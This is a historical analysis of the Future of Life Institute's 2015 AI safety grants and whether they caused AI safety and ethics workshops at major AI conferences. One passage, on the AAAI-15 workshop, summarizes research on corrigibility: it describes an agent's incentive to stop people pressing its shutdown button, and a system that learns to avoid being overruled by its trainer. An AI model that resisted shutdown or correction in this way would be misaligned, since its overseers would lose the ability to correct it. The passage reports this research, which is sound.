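# The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants and the rise of AI safety workshops at AI conferences

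## What were the 2015 grants, and how does a conference workshop come about?

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded about $7 million to 37 projects on keeping artificial intelligence safe and beneficial. FLI is a nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and the rest came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Around that time, researchers were starting to hold workshops on AI safety and ethics at the field's main conferences, and many of the organizers and speakers had FLI grants.

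In its annual report for 2015, *Making a Difference*, FLI credited its January conference, its open letters and its grants with the mainstream AI community's new interest in AI safety, and gave a workshop at one AI conference and a symposium at another as examples. This claim combines three causes, of which the grants came last. The grants may have caused workshops that nobody would otherwise have held, or they may only have brought forward workshops that were coming anyway. They may also have gone to people who were already running workshops, in which case the overlap between grantees and organizers mostly shows that FLI's reviewers picked active researchers. The answer could differ from workshop to workshop, and finding it takes some knowledge of how the grants worked and how a workshop gets onto a conference program.

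### The grant program

The program grew out of a conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015, where 79 people discussed the economics of AI, the prospects for human-level AI, and law and ethics. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, paid for the conference. FLI kept the press out and published no one's remarks without permission, but the program and guest list appear in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), sat on the scientific organizing committee. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), spoke on a panel. Both later won grants, and 13 of the 37 grantees are in the group photograph.

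An open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI followed on January 11. More than 70 researchers had signed it by then, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which had helped organize the conference. Musk's $10 million came four days later. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. The Escapist reported that some would also pay for meetings and outreach to bring academic AI researchers together.

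FLI issued its request for proposals on January 22. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes a first wave of about $6 million in two categories. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would support a small team for up to three years. Center grants, of up to about $1.5 million, would pay to set up a research center on AI policy. Project money could be spent on salaries, relief from teaching, modest travel and equipment, and developing workshops, conferences or lecture series for professionals. FLI advised applicants to state what they would produce and when, and it listed events, publications and software as possible outputs.

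FLI also wanted to fund work that would otherwise not be done. In *An International Request for Proposals*, its published answers to applicants' questions, it warned that it would reject existing research programs recast to fit the theme. Because that rule concerned research, it gives little help in judging whether a grantee's workshop was new.

About 300 applicants requested a total of about $105 million. They submitted short proposals by March 1, and FLI invited some of them to submit full proposals, of up to 15 pages for a project, by May 17. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially, and a panel ranked them in late June. On July 1, FLI announced the 37 awards, which went to roughly one in eight applicants and covered about a sixteenth of the money requested.

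Open Philanthropy, the second funder, had followed the competition since its announcement. Around May it judged that there were more good proposals than the available money could fund, and it added $1,186,000, which allowed more grants. Musk's share was capped at $6 million and had to be paid out in equal instalments of $2 million a year. One- and two-year projects were therefore awkward to fund, because they left part of the later instalments unused. The extra money eased this problem.

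The annual report lists every award with its amount. The totals below come from adding up that list.

| Category | Awards | Total | Smallest and largest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grants | 32 | $4,756,023 | $20,000 and $342,727 |
| Center grant | 1 | $1,500,000 | – |
| Conference and education grants | 4 | $448,807 | $69,000 and $180,000 |
| All awards | 37 | $6,704,830 | |

FLI's totals do not agree with this sum or with each other. The July announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives "about $7 million". The annual report gives $7.1 million in some places and $7 million in another, and a later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The highest figure is close to the two funders' combined contribution of $7,186,000 and may be based on it, and the lowest may reflect awards that shrank at renewal, but these are guesses. The difference does not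 affect the history of the workshops, so "about $7 million" is close enough.

The center grant went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford for a joint Oxford and Cambridge center on AI policy. In January, FLI roughly expected 15 percent of the money to go to education, but the four awards for conferences and education came to under 7 percent. Any large effect on workshops would therefore have to come mainly through the 32 research projects.

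Those projects had modest budgets. Ten of the 32 awards fell below $100,000, the minimum FLI had advertised. In 2017, Open Philanthropy noted with some surprise that many of the three-year projects had budgets averaging around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. FLI paid the multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants, and a committee decided on each renewal after reading the year's progress report. According to FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015), the first payments were due on September 1, 2015, when most projects were to start. One-year grants ended in August 2016 and the rest in August 2018.

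This was still a lot of money for the small field that already worked on long-term AI risk. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the few organizations then working on the subject, at about $1 million each. Musk's yearly instalment matched the two combined. But much of the money went to people outside that field. The grantees included Dietterich and Rossi, the sitting heads of the two general AI conferences, and Manuela Veloso, who had headed one of them as president of AAAI, so all three already knew how a conference works.

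### How a workshop gets onto a conference program

Four conferences matter here. AAAI (named after the association that holds it) and IJCAI are the older two and cover all of artificial intelligence. AAAI held its thirtieth conference in February 2016, and IJCAI held its twenty-fifth that July. NIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, renamed NeurIPS in 2018) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) were the two largest machine learning conferences of the period. The main program at each conference consists largely of papers that have passed review. Workshops run in the days just before or after the main program, usually for one day each, and each workshop's organizers decide its program.

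A workshop starts with a few researchers who want to meet about a topic. They send a proposal to a conference, which publishes a call for proposals months ahead. AAAI's *Call for Proposals* for 2016 asked for about two pages from three or four organizers, covering the topic, the reasons for taking it up now, the format and a list of likely participants. IJCAI asked for two to four organizers who did not all work at the same institution. If a workshop is accepted, its organizers do nearly all the work as volunteers, including setting up the website, issuing the call for papers, inviting speakers and chairing the day.

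Each conference appoints researchers as workshop chairs, who choose among the proposals. IJCAI's chairs considered how much interest the topic was likely to attract, the balance across all the workshops, the organizers' experience and, for a returning workshop, its past attendance. They could also ask organizers to merge similar proposals. NIPS preferred workshops with plenty of open discussion, a high share of confirmed speakers, and both NIPS insiders and outsiders among the organizers and speakers. For 2016, AAAI particularly encouraged interdisciplinary workshops, including ones with organizers from outside AI. A proposal on ethics and society fitted that description well, regardless of who funded its organizers' research.

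A grant could not buy a workshop a place on the program, but it could help cover expenses. The conference typically supplies a room, logistics and some publicity, and participants pay a registration fee. IJCAI reserved the right to cancel workshops that drew too few people to cover their running costs. NIPS did not pay for workshop speakers' travel in 2015, but it told organizers that some past workshops had found outside money to bring in speakers from other fields. It offered free workshop registration to four people per day, while IJCAI offered it to two people per workshop. ICML asked proposers to state whether they had secured funding. None of the four calls offered workshops money for student travel or prizes, so organizers who wanted either had to look for a sponsor.

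These costs depend on the workshop's topic. Machine learning researchers were going to NIPS anyway, on their own laboratories' budgets, so a workshop on a technical topic could fill its program with people already attending. A workshop on the social effects of AI needs lawyers, economists and philosophers, who have no other reason to make the trip. Outside money probably matters more to that kind of workshop, though even there it may affect who speaks more than whether the workshop takes place. Grants can also pay for a student's time or a professor's release from teaching, which seldom shows on a workshop's website.

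NIPS also had a larger format, the symposium. In 2015, as an experiment, it ran up to three symposia in parallel on the last afternoon and evening of the main conference, in spaces for around 1,200 people. NIPS wanted each to have a broad, established theme and, again, did not pay for speakers' travel. One of the three accepted was on the societal impacts of machine learning, and FLI's *AI Activities* (2015) lists it as an event that the institute co-organized and sponsored. Such sponsorship was separate from the 37 grants, although both came from FLI.

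An ordinary workshop is much smaller. *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016) recorded fifteen workshops at that year's conference, each with 25 to 65 participants. One was on AI, ethics and society, and others covered computer poker, smart grids and health informatics.

Even a workshop of fifty people can help a young field a good deal, because researchers working on similar problems in different departments can meet and present unfinished work. The organizers of NeurIPS and of ICLR, another machine learning conference, have written that good workshops "crystallize common problems, explicitly contrast competing frameworks, and clarify essential questions" for a subfield. *Strengthening Subcommunities* (2022), which quotes them, proposes that conferences openly treat workshops as incubators and add the topics that do well to the next call for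 papers. AAAI explicitly meant its workshops for new topics and excluded those that already had regular meetings of their own. Many AI researchers in 2015 had not thought of safety research as part of their field, so a slot at AAAI or NIPS also gave it some respectability.

Luke Muehlhauser studied the history of philanthropy for Open Philanthropy, looking at cases from bioethics to American geriatrics. In *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017), he concluded that funding workshops and conferences is one of the obvious ways to build up a young academic field, and that the obvious ways often work. A handful of brief case studies is weak evidence, but it makes it plausible that FLI's money had some effect of this kind.

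Whether it could have had that effect on a particular workshop depends first on timing, because organizers commit long before the event. The table compares the deadlines in the first round of calls after the Puerto Rico conference with July 1, 2015, the day FLI announced the awards.

| Meeting | Proposals due | Distance from the awards | Planned dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI 2016 workshops | June 15, 2015 | 16 days before | February 12–13, 2016 |
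| NIPS 2015 symposia | July 1, 2015 | same day | December 10, 2015 |
| NIPS 2015 workshops | July 18, 2015 | 17 days after | December 11–12, 2015 |
| IJCAI 2016 workshops | November 3, 2015 | four months after | July 9–11, 2016 |
| ICML 2016 workshops | February 12, 2016 | seven months after | June 25–26, 2016 |

NIPS was to notify its workshop organizers on August 15, two weeks before FLI's first payments were due. IJCAI 2016 was therefore the first of these five for which anyone could have written a proposal with grant money in hand. The grants could still have influenced earlier workshops. A researcher who applied to FLI in March may have planned a workshop in the hope of winning, and organizers have some months after a workshop is accepted to find money for their speakers.

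## Which workshops were planned before the grants existed?

Researchers had planned at least three meetings on AI safety or ethics, and had held two of them, before Musk gave FLI his $10 million. The table compares the dates of these and later meetings with three others: the Puerto Rico conference of January 2–5, 2015, the awards on July 1, 2015, and the first payments, due on September 1, 2015. The last two columns show which of those three dates had passed when proposals closed and when the meeting began. Rows without a topic give the dates for a conference's whole workshop program.

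| Meeting | Proposals due | Decision | Held | Past when proposals closed | Past when the meeting began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI spring symposium on safe motivational systems | 2013 | 2013 | March 24–26, 2014 | none | none |
| NIPS 2014 workshop on fairness and accountability | 2014 | 2014 | December 12, 2014 | none | none |
| AAAI-15 workshop on AI and ethics | June 1, 2014 | July 1, 2014 | January 25, 2015 | none | Puerto Rico |
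| IJCAI-15 workshops | November 15, 2014 | November 22, 2014 | July 25–27, 2015 | none | Puerto Rico, awards |
| ICML 2015 workshops | February 27, 2015 | March 20, 2015 | July 10–11, 2015 | Puerto Rico | Puerto Rico, awards |
| AAAI-16 workshop on AI, ethics and society | June 15, 2015 | July 10 or 15, 2015 | February 13, 2016 | Puerto Rico | all three |
| NIPS 2015 symposium on societal impacts | July 1, 2015 | by mid-July 2015 | December 10, 2015 | Puerto Rico (awards the same day) | all three |
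| NIPS 2015 workshops | July 18, 2015 | August 15, 2015 | December 11–12, 2015 | Puerto Rico, awards | all three |
| IJCAI-16 workshop on ethics for AI | November 3, 2015 | November 24, 2015 | July 9, 2016 | all three | all three |
| ICML 2016 workshops | February 12, 2016 | March 18, 2016 | June 23–24, 2016 | all three | all three |

The table gives the 2016 workshop dates from the correction ICML sent out. Papers for the spring symposium were due on October 4, 2013, so AAAI must have accepted the symposium before then. AAAI gave two decision dates for its 2016 workshops in the same call. NIPS listed its accepted symposia in the call for workshops that closed on July 18, which suggests it had chosen them by about mid-July.

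### Meetings held in 2014

AAAI holds small symposia each spring, apart from its main conference. One of the six at Stanford in 2014 was "Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement", chaired by Mark Waser of the Digital Wisdom Institute. In his call for papers, Waser asked how to build a machine that reaches human-level intelligence by repeatedly improving itself, and how to give it safe or moral motives. The papers came in before FLI existed.

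The AAAI proceedings contain ten papers. One proposed ways to evaluate whether an artificial general intelligence (a system with abilities as broad as a person's) is safe, and another discussed how to design rewards for systems that learn by trial and error. A third set out to debunk "fallacies in the theory of AI motivation", so the symposium included critics of the usual arguments about risk. Steve Omohundro, who had already written about the dangers of self-improving AI, gave an invited talk. His abstract, in Self-Aware Systems' *Stanford AAAI Talk* (2014), began with companies' recent moves into AI and robotics, including Facebook's new AI laboratory and Foxconn's plan to buy a million robots.

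Two other symposia in the series covered formal verification in human-machine systems and trust in autonomous systems. FLI later funded several projects on verification. Because spring symposia are smaller than the main conference, these meetings are better evidence that such topics could be accepted than that many AI researchers cared about them.

The fairness workshop at NIPS was closer to the mainstream. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organized the workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, which took place in Montreal on December 12, 2014. They wanted to know how to remove discriminatory bias from a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories, such as good and bad credit risks) without losing accuracy, and how to test whether existing classifiers comply with a policy.

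In their abstract on NeurIPS's page for the workshop, Hardt and Barocas also explained why they were holding it that year. At the start of 2014 President Obama had ordered a 90-day review of "big data". The resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and called for more technical expertise and research on the problem. Hardt and Barocas presented the workshop as an answer to that call. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who attended, was delighted that it had happened at all. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she recalled leaving her job in 2011 to study these questions, when as far as she knew nobody else was thinking about them.

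The documented cause of this workshop was a White House report. The workshop covered discrimination by systems already in use, which is quite different from the long-term risks that had brought FLI's founders together. If fairness workshops are counted under "safety and ethics", the total will therefore include some growth that began independently of the grants.

### The workshop at AAAI-15

The AAAI conference of January 2015 (AAAI-15) is the most important case, because FLI later named the conference's ethics workshop as a sign of the institute's influence. Planning started in the spring of 2014. *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Wong, 2014), dated May 2, invited proposals by June 1 and promised decisions by July 1. It particularly encouraged interdisciplinary workshops, in much the same words that AAAI used for 2016. This encouragement, which made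 AAAI a good home for a workshop on ethics, therefore came before FLI's conference, open letter and grants.

Accepted organizers' calls for papers were then due on July 18, submissions on October 14, preliminary lists of participants on November 17 and final papers on November 25. The last deadline was more than five weeks before the Puerto Rico conference.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher then working in Sydney, organized the workshop and edited its papers. He was not the named lead researcher on any of FLI's 37 grants. The workshop took place on January 25, 2015, in Austin, Texas (Walsh 2015, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*), and was one of 16 at the conference, according to *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Series* (2015). Walsh co-wrote those reports with many others, including Rossi and Veloso, who both later received grants. Organizers usually write up their own workshops for this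 series, so Rossi and Veloso were probably running their own AAAI workshops before either had a grant.

Several of the 14 papers listed in AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* are about machine ethics, the attempt to build moral rules or judgment into a machine. Others discuss whether a system may lie to persuade someone, how AI will affect work and leisure, and how to teach AI ethics with science fiction. Judging by their titles, about five deal with the safety of highly capable systems. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wrote one of these, on the physics of "friendly" AI. Kaj Sotala wrote another, on teaching concepts to a safe autonomous AI, and later won a $20,000 grant for a project on nearly the same subject.

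The best known of the five is "Corrigibility", by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI announced it on October 18, 2014, in *New paper: "Corrigibility"*. "Corrigibility" defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist.

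"Corrigibility" uses a shutdown button to study how to build an agent that lets its programmers correct it. Suppose that programmers build an agent to maximize a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every outcome. Being switched off will usually mean a lower score, so the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. The programmers could give it a high score for shutting down when someone presses the button, but then it may have a reason to get the button pressed. A good solution would remove both incentives. It would also have to carry over to any new subsystems the agent builds and survive any changes the agent makes to itself. The paper examines several proposals, finds that none meets all of these requirements, and leaves the problem open.

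MIRI therefore brought a technical problem about advanced AI to a mainstream AI conference in 2014–15 without any money from the 2015 grants. Fallenstein won one of those grants, worth $250,000, in July 2015. Like Sotala, Fallenstein had work at AAAI before FLI had grants to give, as one would expect if FLI's reviewers were picking people already active in the field.

The workshop brought together MIRI's researchers and people working on more immediate problems. A speaker from Liverpool described the day in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*. Nearly all the talks used the trolley problem, in which a bystander can switch a runaway train onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. Researchers asked whether it matters if a computer makes the choice, and whether a computer that only advises a human may lie about the person on the second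 track.

Michael and Susan Anderson focused more on health care, particularly on when a patient's failure to take medication is serious enough that a machine should report it. They proposed comparing a machine's choices with those of a board of ethicists and having the machine learn from the ethicists' explanations.

The Liverpool team instead put an ethical filter on top of a robot's ordinary decision-making and used model-checking, a method of proving properties of a program, to show that the filter worked as its programmer intended. Some in the audience doubted that a separate layer could cope with more complicated situations. Many preferred a single utility function covering ethics and everything else. The speaker pointed out that such a system might learn to avoid situations where a human trainer would overrule it, and cited "Corrigibility" as work on that problem.

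The known participants include the Andersons, Soares, Tegmark and the Liverpool speaker. At least one researcher from Japan also took part. Hokkaido University's *Morality here and there* (2015) records a conversation with the Andersons about machine ethics and describes a plan to test moral algorithms on people from different cultures. AAAI planned for 25 to 65 people at each workshop.

AI's effects on society also received a good deal of attention in the rest of the conference. *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Morris, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) mentions a tutorial on technological unemployment, invited talks on the future of AI and of human work, and a debate on autonomous weapons, which Dietterich moderated. The dates leave very little time for Puerto Rico to have influenced these events, but they do not rule out some influence, because organizers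 can add a talk or a debate to a program fairly late.

### FLI's claim about the workshop

In its 2015 annual report, FLI credited new interest to its conference, open letters and grants, and gave the workshop at AAAI-15 as its first example. FLI called the workshop the first annual International Workshop on AI, Ethics, and Society and dated it to "spring of 2015".

Walsh's workshop took place in January, not in the spring, and FLI's year-end newsletter, Conn (2015), *2015: An Amazing Year in Review*, dates it correctly. AAAI did hold symposia on March 23–25, but *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Spring Symposium Series* lists none on ethics. The wrong date makes FLI's claim look more plausible than it is, because it puts two or three months between the Puerto Rico conference and the workshop. The workshop met 20 days after the conference ended and ten days after Musk's gift. AAAI had accepted it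 more than six months earlier, and FLI would not name the grant winners for another five months.

So the conference and the open letter cannot have caused the workshop, and neither can the grants, which came later still. None of them can have caused the papers either, because the authors had finished them by late November 2014.

FLI's claim could also mean something weaker, that the conference and the letter affected what happened at AAAI once people arrived. This is quite possible. Conn reports that Tegmark, Rossi, Stuart Russell and FLI's Richard Mallah all went to AAAI-15 and urged researchers to consider safety. Russell, who would win the largest project grant, spoke to about 500 people about the long-term future of AI. Tegmark spoke at Walsh's workshop and presented the grant program at a separate session on research funding. FLI had issued its request for proposals only days before,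 on January 22.

At this stage, then, the conference was helping the grant program find applicants. Some of the people Tegmark spoke to at AAAI may well have applied. FLI's presence may also have drawn a few more people to the ethics workshop, but that is a much smaller effect than the annual report implies.

### The summer conferences of 2015

Every workshop selected through IJCAI-15's call for proposals, whatever its topic, was on the program more than two weeks before the Puerto Rico conference. Proposals closed on November 15, 2014, and IJCAI was due to notify organizers a week later and announce the full program on December 15 (IJCAI, 2014). The workshops met in Buenos Aires more than three weeks after FLI announced the awards, so sorting them by event date would put them after the grants.

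IJCAI had already extended its deadline to the November date. Three days before it passed, the organizers were still encouraging people to submit proposals even if their program committees were incomplete. They seem to have wanted more proposals. If so, a group with a reasonable idea for an ethics workshop had a chance of being accepted without a funder's backing.

FLI and its grantees did appear at IJCAI-15 in other ways. Russell and Walsh presented an open letter there calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Michael Wooldridge chaired a panel on who should speak for the AI community, described in AI Matters (2015), with Rossi, Russell and Veloso among the six panelists. Wooldridge and these three panelists had all won FLI grants that month. A letter or a panel takes much less time to arrange than a workshop with its own call for papers, so one would expect the events of early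 2015 to affect letters and panels first.

ICML 2015 is a less clear case. According to ICML's *Call for Workshops*, proposals were due on February 27, about seven weeks after Puerto Rico and two days before FLI's deadline for initial grant applications. A researcher could have read the open letter in January and submitted a short workshop proposal on safety in time. The prospect of a grant could also have encouraged this, but the awards could not have, since ICML was to choose its workshops in March and hold them on July 10 and 11, before any project had received money. FLI's own contribution to that conference was a booth, where Mallah talked to hundreds of researchers about safety.

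### The first season the awards could have affected

The second AAAI ethics workshop, in February 2016, came after the first payments, and grantees filled much of its afternoon. But its organizers had to propose it by June 15, 2015, when nobody outside FLI's review process could know who would win grants. At most, they could have been encouraged by FLI's earlier invitation to the stronger applicants to submit full proposals by May 17.

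They also had a good argument that did not depend on FLI. In its call for 2016, AAAI asked proposers to discuss earlier workshops in their area, which it had not done for 2015. Walsh's workshop was an obvious precedent, and FLI's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), the page for the second workshop, describes that workshop as following a successful one at AAAI-15. The grants could still have shaped the program, since papers were not due until October 23.

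The organizers of the NIPS symposium on the societal impacts of machine learning must have settled its theme and most of its speakers before the grant winners were public. Proposals were due on the day of the awards, and NIPS required most of the proposed speakers to have confirmed by then. Later changes to the program needed the general chairs' approval. FLI helped to organize and sponsor the symposium, but the awards came too late to have prompted it.

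The ordinary NIPS workshops in December 2015 were the first that a researcher could have proposed after winning a grant, with 17 days to do so. That was enough time for someone with a plan and a few willing speakers, but NIPS favored proposals with a high share of confirmed speakers, which would have made it harder to start from scratch. By December, a grantee could at least have used the money for travel or a student's time. According to its annual report, FLI spent about $2.6 million on research grants in 2015, mostly in first instalments, which was 89 percent of its $2.9 million total spending.

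The awards could therefore have affected conferences no earlier than the winter of 2015–16, and for most of that season's meetings they could have affected only the speakers and the program. The summer of 2016 was the first in which researchers could have planned a workshop from the start with FLI's money already in their budgets. Wooldridge, a grantee, was on the committee for the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* workshop at IJCAI that July.

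## How did grant money reach workshops?

FLI's money could reach a workshop in four ways. FLI made a few grants specifically for meetings. Researchers with ordinary project grants could spend part of the money on a workshop. They could also use it for salaries and travel, which gave them and their students time to organize workshops and present at them. Finally, FLI could sponsor an event or help run it separately from the grants. The grants for meetings are the best documented, but none went to a workshop at the four main conferences.

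### Grants for meetings

FLI made four conference and education grants in 2015, worth $448,807 in total.

| Lead researcher | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | $180,000 | Three expert meetings on controlling autonomous systems |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | $111,757 | Training in reasoning skills for 45 AI students |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | $88,050 | A summer program for gifted high school students |
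| Moshe Vardi, Rice University | $69,000 | A one-day summit in Washington on AI and work |

In its request for proposals, FLI gave two examples of education and outreach: summer or winter schools for graduate students and postdocs, and non-technical courses or symposia for journalists, policymakers and other opinion leaders. FLI had not asked for conference workshops in this category, so a professor who wanted to run one at NIPS had little reason to apply under it.

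Salamon and Steinhardt's grants, together worth $199,807, were for teaching. Salamon proposed a "workshop" for 2016, but Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, describes a training course with follow-up contact for the students. Steinhardt and four others had founded his program in 2012, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, and it took 30 to 35 teenagers for two weeks each summer. Some of them may have gone on to AI research, but too late to affect the workshops of 2015 and 2016.

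Wallach, who works on the ethics of technology, got the idea for his project at the Puerto Rico conference. In the project's draft final report, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, he recalls how few of the people there worked on machine ethics, engineering ethics or accidents in complex systems. He applied with Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, who also won research grants. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in Garrison, New York, ran the project, which held three two-day meetings of 20 to 25 people each.

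That is at most $60,000 a meeting, or $2,400 to $3,000 per participant. The true cost was probably lower, because the proposal also included a special report and two public symposia. A workshop at AAAI or NIPS should cost an outside funder much less.

Wallach's meetings probably began too late to prompt the second AAAI ethics workshop or the 2016 IJCAI and ICML workshops, though they could have affected who spoke at the two summer conferences' workshops. His draft report dates the start of the series to the fall of 2015. But FLI describes a meeting on April 24–26, 2016, as the first, and so does Wallach in the slides of a talk, *Silo-Busting* (2017). The later date is more likely. By then, the AAAI workshop had taken place and the calls for the IJCAI and ICML workshops had closed.

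The April meeting introduced researchers from different fields to each other, and included people from the US Office of Naval Research, the World Economic Forum and the engineering association IEEE. The second meeting, set for October 30 to November 1, 2016, was about building machines that respect human values. Its organizers invited some scientists who had not worked on the problem, hoping they would take it up. Recruiting newcomers is the most plausible way the grant could have influenced later conference workshops. Wallach's slides list the third meeting for April 2018.

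The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* mentions two public events at the end of the project, in New York and at Yale. Russell, Selman, Rossi and Wallach were on the New York panel, which appears in Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They mainly recommended holding an international congress on governing AI by November 2019. They also wanted universities to train more people across AI, social science and ethics, and funders to pay for detailed studies of AI in particular sectors, starting with health care.

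In the draft report, Wallach credits the meetings with a "seminal role" in creating a worldwide network of people working on AI safety and ethics. He also admits that their role in the field's growing understanding of the issues is "impossible to measure". His claim about the network is less convincing than this admission, because several of the most prominent participants were active before the first meeting. Thomas Dietterich, for example, gave his presidential address to AAAI on making AI robust ten weeks before that meeting.

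Vardi's summit took longer to arrange. He planned it for spring 2017, but it moved to December 12 of that year, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Moshe Vardi*. Vardi wanted to get the effect of technology on jobs onto the national agenda, and chose Washington so that policymakers would come. The Computing Research Association's *Summit on Technology and Jobs* (2017) lists the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee on wages, Google's Vint Cerf on innovation, and sessions on retail, driverless vehicles and retraining. FLI was one of 13 listed sponsors, along with Google, Microsoft Research and AAAI, so the grant probably covered only part of the cost.

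Wallach and Vardi's awards total $249,000, under 4 percent of the money FLI awarded. They were the only awards FLI made specifically for meetings of professionals, and they went to small expert meetings and a policy summit.

### Workshop costs inside research grants

Few researchers seem to have made workshops a main part of their plans for a project grant. FLI published summaries of 34 of the 37 projects (those of Francesca Rossi, André Platzer and Heather Roff are missing). Only Wallach, Vardi and Salamon promised a meeting of any kind in their summaries. Adrian Weller of Cambridge mentioned workshops only as places where he might present his results.

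The summaries are weak evidence, however, because FLI limited them to about 200 words. For example, the summary from Katja Grace, who works on forecasting AI progress at her project AI Impacts, covers only research and articles. But *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), posted on July 4, three days after the awards, reports $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, enough to pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for things like workshops and the website. Other grantees may also have set aside small amounts for workshops without mentioning them in public.

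FLI also published a list headed "Workshops Funded". Only two of its 11 entries were workshops at one of the four conferences, one at ICML and one at IJCAI, both in the summer of 2016. Most of the rest were smaller meetings that grantees or their colleagues arranged. The new Oxford and Cambridge policy center held two, one on the control of advanced AI and one on policy. Members of Vincent Conitzer's team ran or helped run two on machine morality, with audiences of about 50 and 20. Michael Wooldridge and his Oxford colleagues held a one-day meeting mainly for nearby research centers.

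The largest event on the list was a 22-day series of talks and workshops in Berkeley, which MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute ran in May and June 2016. More than 50 people from 25 institutions took part, including Russell, Selman, Rossi and Dietterich. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* (2016) mentions free food and limited help with travel and accommodation. MIRI could have used some of Fallenstein's grant for these costs. The series ended just before ICML, so visitors could go straight there.

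The list seems to use "funded" loosely. It includes a January 2016 symposium at New York University, with speakers from Alphabet, Facebook and DeepMind. The description is a first-person account by one of the speakers, evidently Dietterich. FLI names the same six organizers for the symposium as for the ICML workshop, which looks like a copying error. Nothing in the entry indicates that a grant paid for more than a speaker's trip, and it may not have covered even that.

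Another entry is an AAAI fall symposium on machine learning in embedded systems, which Dietterich organized with researchers from Boeing and Microsoft. It opened on November 12, 2015, ten weeks after FLI's first payments were due. The three organizers must have done much of the planning before those payments, so the grant probably helped with the costs of a meeting that was going ahead anyway.

### Paid time and travel

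Much of the project money presumably went to paying people, who could then spend some of their work time writing workshop papers, reviewing submissions or organizing an event.

The link between grant and workshop is fairly clear in a few cases. Nathan Fulton, who worked with Platzer at Carnegie Mellon, spoke at a workshop there in April 2016 on safe AI for physical systems such as cars, and FLI notes that the grant supported the work he presented. Paula Boddington, a philosopher on Wooldridge's project, was the main contact for the ethics workshop at IJCAI that summer. The grant probably paid for at least some of the time she spent organizing it.

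Travel money is harder to trace, because FLI's long list of the talks and meetings in which grantees took part rarely shows who paid. Bas Steunebrink, a postdoc at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, went to AAAI in Phoenix, MIRI's series in Berkeley and a conference in New York, all in 2016. He had an award of $196,650, and a postdoc could well have needed the grant to make all three trips. But the list also includes Dietterich's presidential address, which he would have given without FLI's funding.

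Any one workshop probably used only a small amount of grant money. A yearly budget of $60,000 was common among the three-year projects. If all of it went to one person's pay, two weeks spent organizing a workshop would cost about $2,300. This is only an illustration, since no public source gives the hours. Two paid weeks could still make a real difference to a volunteer organizer.

The research grants probably did more to fill workshop programs than to increase the number of workshops. The funded projects were producing safety papers from late 2015 on, and the researchers needed somewhere to present them. More good submissions would make a safety workshop easier to fill, even if its organizers had no grant.

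### FLI's own sponsorship and volunteers

FLI also supported conference workshops directly. On its list of AI activities, FLI says it sponsored the 2015 NIPS symposium and workshops at ICML in June 2016 and NIPS that December. It says it co-organized the 2016 AAAI ethics workshop, but does not mention sponsoring it.

The list gives no amounts, but FLI's annual reports can be used to estimate an upper limit. In its 2015 report, FLI gave the share of spending that went to conferences and said it went mainly to the Puerto Rico meeting. In 2016, according to FLI, the main cost was preparing for a larger conference on beneficial AI, held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. If "mainly" means more than half, the most that could have been left for other events is as follows.

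| Year | Total spending | Share for conferences | Amount for conferences | Most that could remain for other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.9 million | 5% | $145,000 | $72,500 |
| 2016 | $2.6 million | 6% | $156,000 | $78,000 |

So FLI had at most about $150,000 over the two years for sponsoring workshops and for any other event costs in this category. In its 2016 report FLI named three conference workshops that it had supported, at AAAI, ICML and NIPS. If the whole of that year's remainder had gone to these three, each would have received $26,000. The real amounts were probably much lower, because "mainly" often means well over half. (The percentages are rounded, so the limits are approximate.)

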